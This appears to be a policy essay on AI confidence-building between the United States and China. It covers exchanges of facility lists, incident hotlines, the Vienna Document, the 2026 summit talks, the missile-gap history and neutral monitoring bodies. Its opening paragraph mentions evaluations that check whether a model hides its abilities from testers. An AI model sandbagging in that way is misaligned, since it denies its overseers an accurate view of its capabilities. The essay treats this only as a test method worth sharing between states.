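States need to sort test methods by risk before sharing them. A description of how to check whether a model hides its abilities from its testers would be useful to both countries and hard to turn into a weapon. A list of questions that separates models that can help make a pathogen from those that can't is riskier to share, because the questions themselves may give clues to the answers. Test results are more sensitive still, since a rival could use a poor result to choose which model to attack.

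Totals rank low because budget headings are unreliable. If the Pentagon had sent Beijing its headline AI figures for 2026 and 2027, Chinese analysts might have concluded that American spending had quadrupled in a year, even though the two figures mostly cover different things.

India and Pakistan have given each other lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, even after fighting a war in 1999, so exchanging lists of data centres may be less unrealistic than it looks. The two states have also agreed not to attack the listed facilities, which gives each a reason to include a site and makes revealing it less risky. The lists prove little, since neither side can inspect the other's facilities and each has suspected the other of leaving some out. A similar promise not to attack listed data centres might make states more willing to exchange lists, though they would still worry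 about sabotage and cyberattacks, which are harder to trace than bombs.

### The hotline, the Vienna Document and UN spending reports

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the following year. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate. President Johnson used this hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were for, before Soviet commanders could mistake them for an intervention.

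According to War on the Rocks, the two sides acted on the idea in 1987, when they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The centres have also carried routine messages, such as notices of missile launches, which gave their staff regular practice that an AI channel reserved for catastrophes would not provide.

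A channel is also useful only if the other side is willing to talk. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. Naming a point of contact takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence that a government will use it.

The Vienna Document requires much more. States in Europe, Central Asia and North America exchange details of their forces and defence plans every year, accept a small number of inspections, and give at least 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 or more troops. They must invite observers to exercises with 13,000 or more. Russia declared about 12,700 troops for its *Zapad* exercise with Belarus in 2017, and Western governments suspected that the true number was several times higher. An AI threshold would invite the same behaviour. For example, if states had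 to give notice of sites with 5,000 or more chips, they could build many sites with 4,900.

The document also lets a state ask a neighbour about unusual military activity and expect an answer within 48 hours. Ukraine asked Russia in February 2022, as Russian troops gathered near its border, and said that it received no answer. Russia invaded less than two weeks later. The procedure did not stop the invasion, but the refusal to answer was some evidence that it was coming. When Russia stopped sharing its data altogether in 2023, foreign governments still had their own intelligence, though they could no longer compare it with what Russia reported. This is a good reason to keep tracking a state that has promised to report.

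Participation in an information exchange can fall when states face little penalty for silence and gain little from taking part, as it has in UN reporting on military spending. Since the early 1980s, the UN has asked all its members to report their military spending each year on a standard form. Around 80 did so in 2002, near the peak. By the late 2010s, fewer than 50 did, or about a quarter of the members at most. Many of the others publish a budget at home, so their spending is not necessarily secret. But domestic budgets use different headings, and the form was meant to make them comparable.

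A government's own figure may also be incomplete. China's official defence budget for 2024 was about $231 billion, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated its military spending at $314 billion, over a third more. If China reported an AI total in the same way, other governments would still need independent estimates to know what it had left out.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

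The United States and China started with the two items at the top of the table. Before Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two governments could notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. After the summit, Washington announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with an exchange due by November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and work together to prevent its misuse.

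The United States and China did not settle on a name for the technology. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese foreign ministry kept referring to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. The difference could matter when officials define an incident. A channel for super intelligence might not cover a fairly simple program that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, even though that mistake could start a fight.

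In a 10 November speech described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes notes that the Chinese summary of the plan did not list this exchange. A week after the speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after receiving a notice.

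Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The public knows of two results, both from American officials. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

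The Chinese account is much narrower. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions, guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel. It presents human control as something Xi said, although it uses "agreed" for drawing up an action plan for the relationship. Bessent may still have described a real agreement, since Xi could have accepted the point in private and official summaries leave a lot out. But a Chinese officer who read only his own government's account would not know that the rule existed.

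The two phrases also set different requirements. An army could keep AI "under human control" by giving a commander the ability to switch it off, while still letting it choose targets by itself. Bessent's version would require a person to take part in the decisions.

According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. The White House had not published an account of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. By contrast, after Biden and Xi met in November 2024, both governments published summaries affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment also lacked verification, but each government could quote the other's summary back to it.

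The November exchange produced no public text, incident threshold or list of contacts. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue, since neither Xinhua nor Bessent, in the interview The Straits Times reports, mentioned one. The governments may have agreed on more in private, and an incident channel can work without being public. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where a short joint text would be better evidence of progress than another interview.

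American politics may limit what follows the Shenzhen meeting. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, and analysts told CNA that Beijing was prepared to respond to further restrictions with its own. Democrats had also won both chambers of Congress, which makes it harder for Trump to deliver what he promises.

Writing in War on the Rocks before Shenzhen, Lonergan argues that the September arrangements are confidence-building measures and that observers should judge them as such. They don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan expects little from AI arms control at present, because the great powers don't have much interest in new treaties and neither Washington nor Beijing knows how large the military advantages of AI will be. But both fear an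 accidental war. The article cites a false, AI-generated intelligence report that reportedly came close to starting a war between them in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

Lonergan is somewhat optimistic because Washington and Moscow managed such measures during the Cold War, but warns that negotiating them can become an end in itself. That is a real danger here, with a third summit in one year and still no definition of an incident. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. If so, the next useful step is probably small, such as having two named offices send each other a test message every week.

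### Whether tracking feeds the race

Knowing more about a rival could make a state more anxious, although the case for sharing information assumes that it makes a state calmer. A published comparison of American and Chinese chips, papers or budgets shows one government that it is behind and gives its armed forces an argument for more money. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and a leader who believes this may read a tracker's chart as a measure of who is winning.

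The best-known example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The predictions and estimates for 1961 fell as the evidence improved:

| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961 |
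|---|---|
| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist, 1958 | 1,000 |
| US intelligence estimate, February 1960 | 140–200 by the middle of the year |
| US intelligence estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| US intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Actual number deployed | About 4 |

The United States already had dozens of intercontinental missiles, so the gap was in its favour. Satellite photographs did most to correct the overestimate of the Soviet force. The first successful American spy satellite returned film in August 1960, and by September 1961 analysts had seen enough of the possible missile sites to rule out a large force. Even then, their lowest estimate was more than twice the true number.

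The episode therefore supports tracking more than it supports the objection. A lack of evidence frightened Americans because it left columnists, the Air Force and politicians free to guess. Better counts ended the belief in a Soviet lead.

Satellite intelligence did not end the build-up. The Kennedy administration went on to order hundreds of Minuteman missiles, and the force reached 1,000 in 1967 under President Johnson. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that with more accurate information about *planned* Soviet forces, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. He had an obvious interest in blaming the information, but the distinction between current and planned forces is important. Satellites could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961 but could not reveal how many it meant to have in 1967. AI trackers face a similar limit when they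 count a rival's chips without knowing what it has ordered for the next two years.

Correcting the count also had a drawback. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, said in a speech that the United States had the stronger nuclear forces. The speech reassured Americans and allies, but it also exposed Khrushchev's bluff about his missiles. Some historians think this exposure helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba the next year. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off usually concerns what a state reveals about itself, but a rival can also expose a state's weakness, with or without its permission.

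Uncertainty can drive a race even if neither side wants to be ahead. In a hypothetical case, two cautious states each want to match the highest plausible estimate of the other's chips. Both start with 100,000, and their estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.4. The first state increases its stock to 140,000 to be safe. The second then has to allow for 196,000, so it increases its own stock to that number. After five such steps, one of them has about 538,000 chips. If the estimates could be wrong by a factor of only 1.1, that state would have about 161,000 after five steps. If both sides had exact counts and believed them, they would stay at 100,000.

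The arithmetic fails if one of the states wants a lead, because it can then use an exact count to work out how much to build. It also fails if politicians quote only the top of a range. Trackers can reduce this second risk somewhat by publishing the central estimate first, saying what would make it too high, and correcting old figures as prominently as they announced them. They can also avoid ranking countries by measures, such as the number of research papers, that have little to do with military strength.

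### Who should keep the count

A count reassures a rival only if the rival believes it. National intelligence agencies have the best sources, including intercepted messages and agents, but they can seldom reveal them, and they serve one side. In 2003 Colin Powell presented American intelligence on Iraq's weapons to the UN Security Council, and much of it was wrong. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, many European governments doubted American warnings that turned out to be right. Beijing would have little reason to accept an American estimate of China's chips, and Washington would have little reason to accept a Chinese estimate of America's.

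Private trackers can publish their evidence, so a rival can check it. If Epoch AI says a building has 14 cooling fans, a Chinese analyst can buy the image and count them. But private groups are not necessarily neutral. CSET, which studied the PLA's contracts, is in Washington, and its first director had run a research agency for the American intelligence services. Its findings have also helped make the case for chip controls. A Chinese official could accept every contract in its database and still see the project as part of an American campaign. Such suspicion may be one reason Chinese journals and tenders have become harder for foreigners to access.

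Private scientists have sometimes arranged monitoring that rival governments could not agree on. In 1986, while Washington and Moscow were deadlocked over how to verify a nuclear test ban, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for seismic stations near the main Soviet test site and the American site in Nevada. American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet site that summer, and the scientists shared the data. They had no power to judge compliance, but they showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments on its territory.

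A neutral body has the best chance of convincing both sides, if they let it do the work. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna has more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories planned or in operation around the world. It gives its member states the same data, so governments that distrust its analysis can do their own. It has detected every nuclear test North Korea has announced. The treaty has not entered into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it, yet both take part in the monitoring.

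UNIDIR, whose papers on verification helped define the subject, is the nearest thing to a neutral candidate for AI. It set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in the summer of 2026 with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October it announced a forum on military AI for participants from every relevant sector, along with work on AI misuse by armed groups and voluntary guidelines for industry. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do.

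Because all five nuclear powers fund the centre, none of them can easily dismiss it as a rival's instrument. But relying on them could also make the centre overcautious. Finding that a funder had hidden a data centre would be far more useful than holding conferences, but that funder might then withdraw its support. None of the work announced so far includes counting chips, data centres or weapons. UNIDIR would need technical staff, satellite images and permission to publish to track these, and a state might still hide its most important sites.

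Rival states could start with an exercise that reveals very little. UNIDIR could choose ten large data centres whose locations are already public, five in the United States and five in China, and give the same satellite images to an American and a Chinese institute. Each institute would estimate the power and the number of chips at all ten sites and publish its calculations. If the estimates for a site differed by a factor of three, the two teams could find out whether they had counted different numbers of cooling fans or assumed different chips. Neither government would have to give inspectors access to a site, and both would learn how far to trust the other's figures before they needed them in a negotiation.
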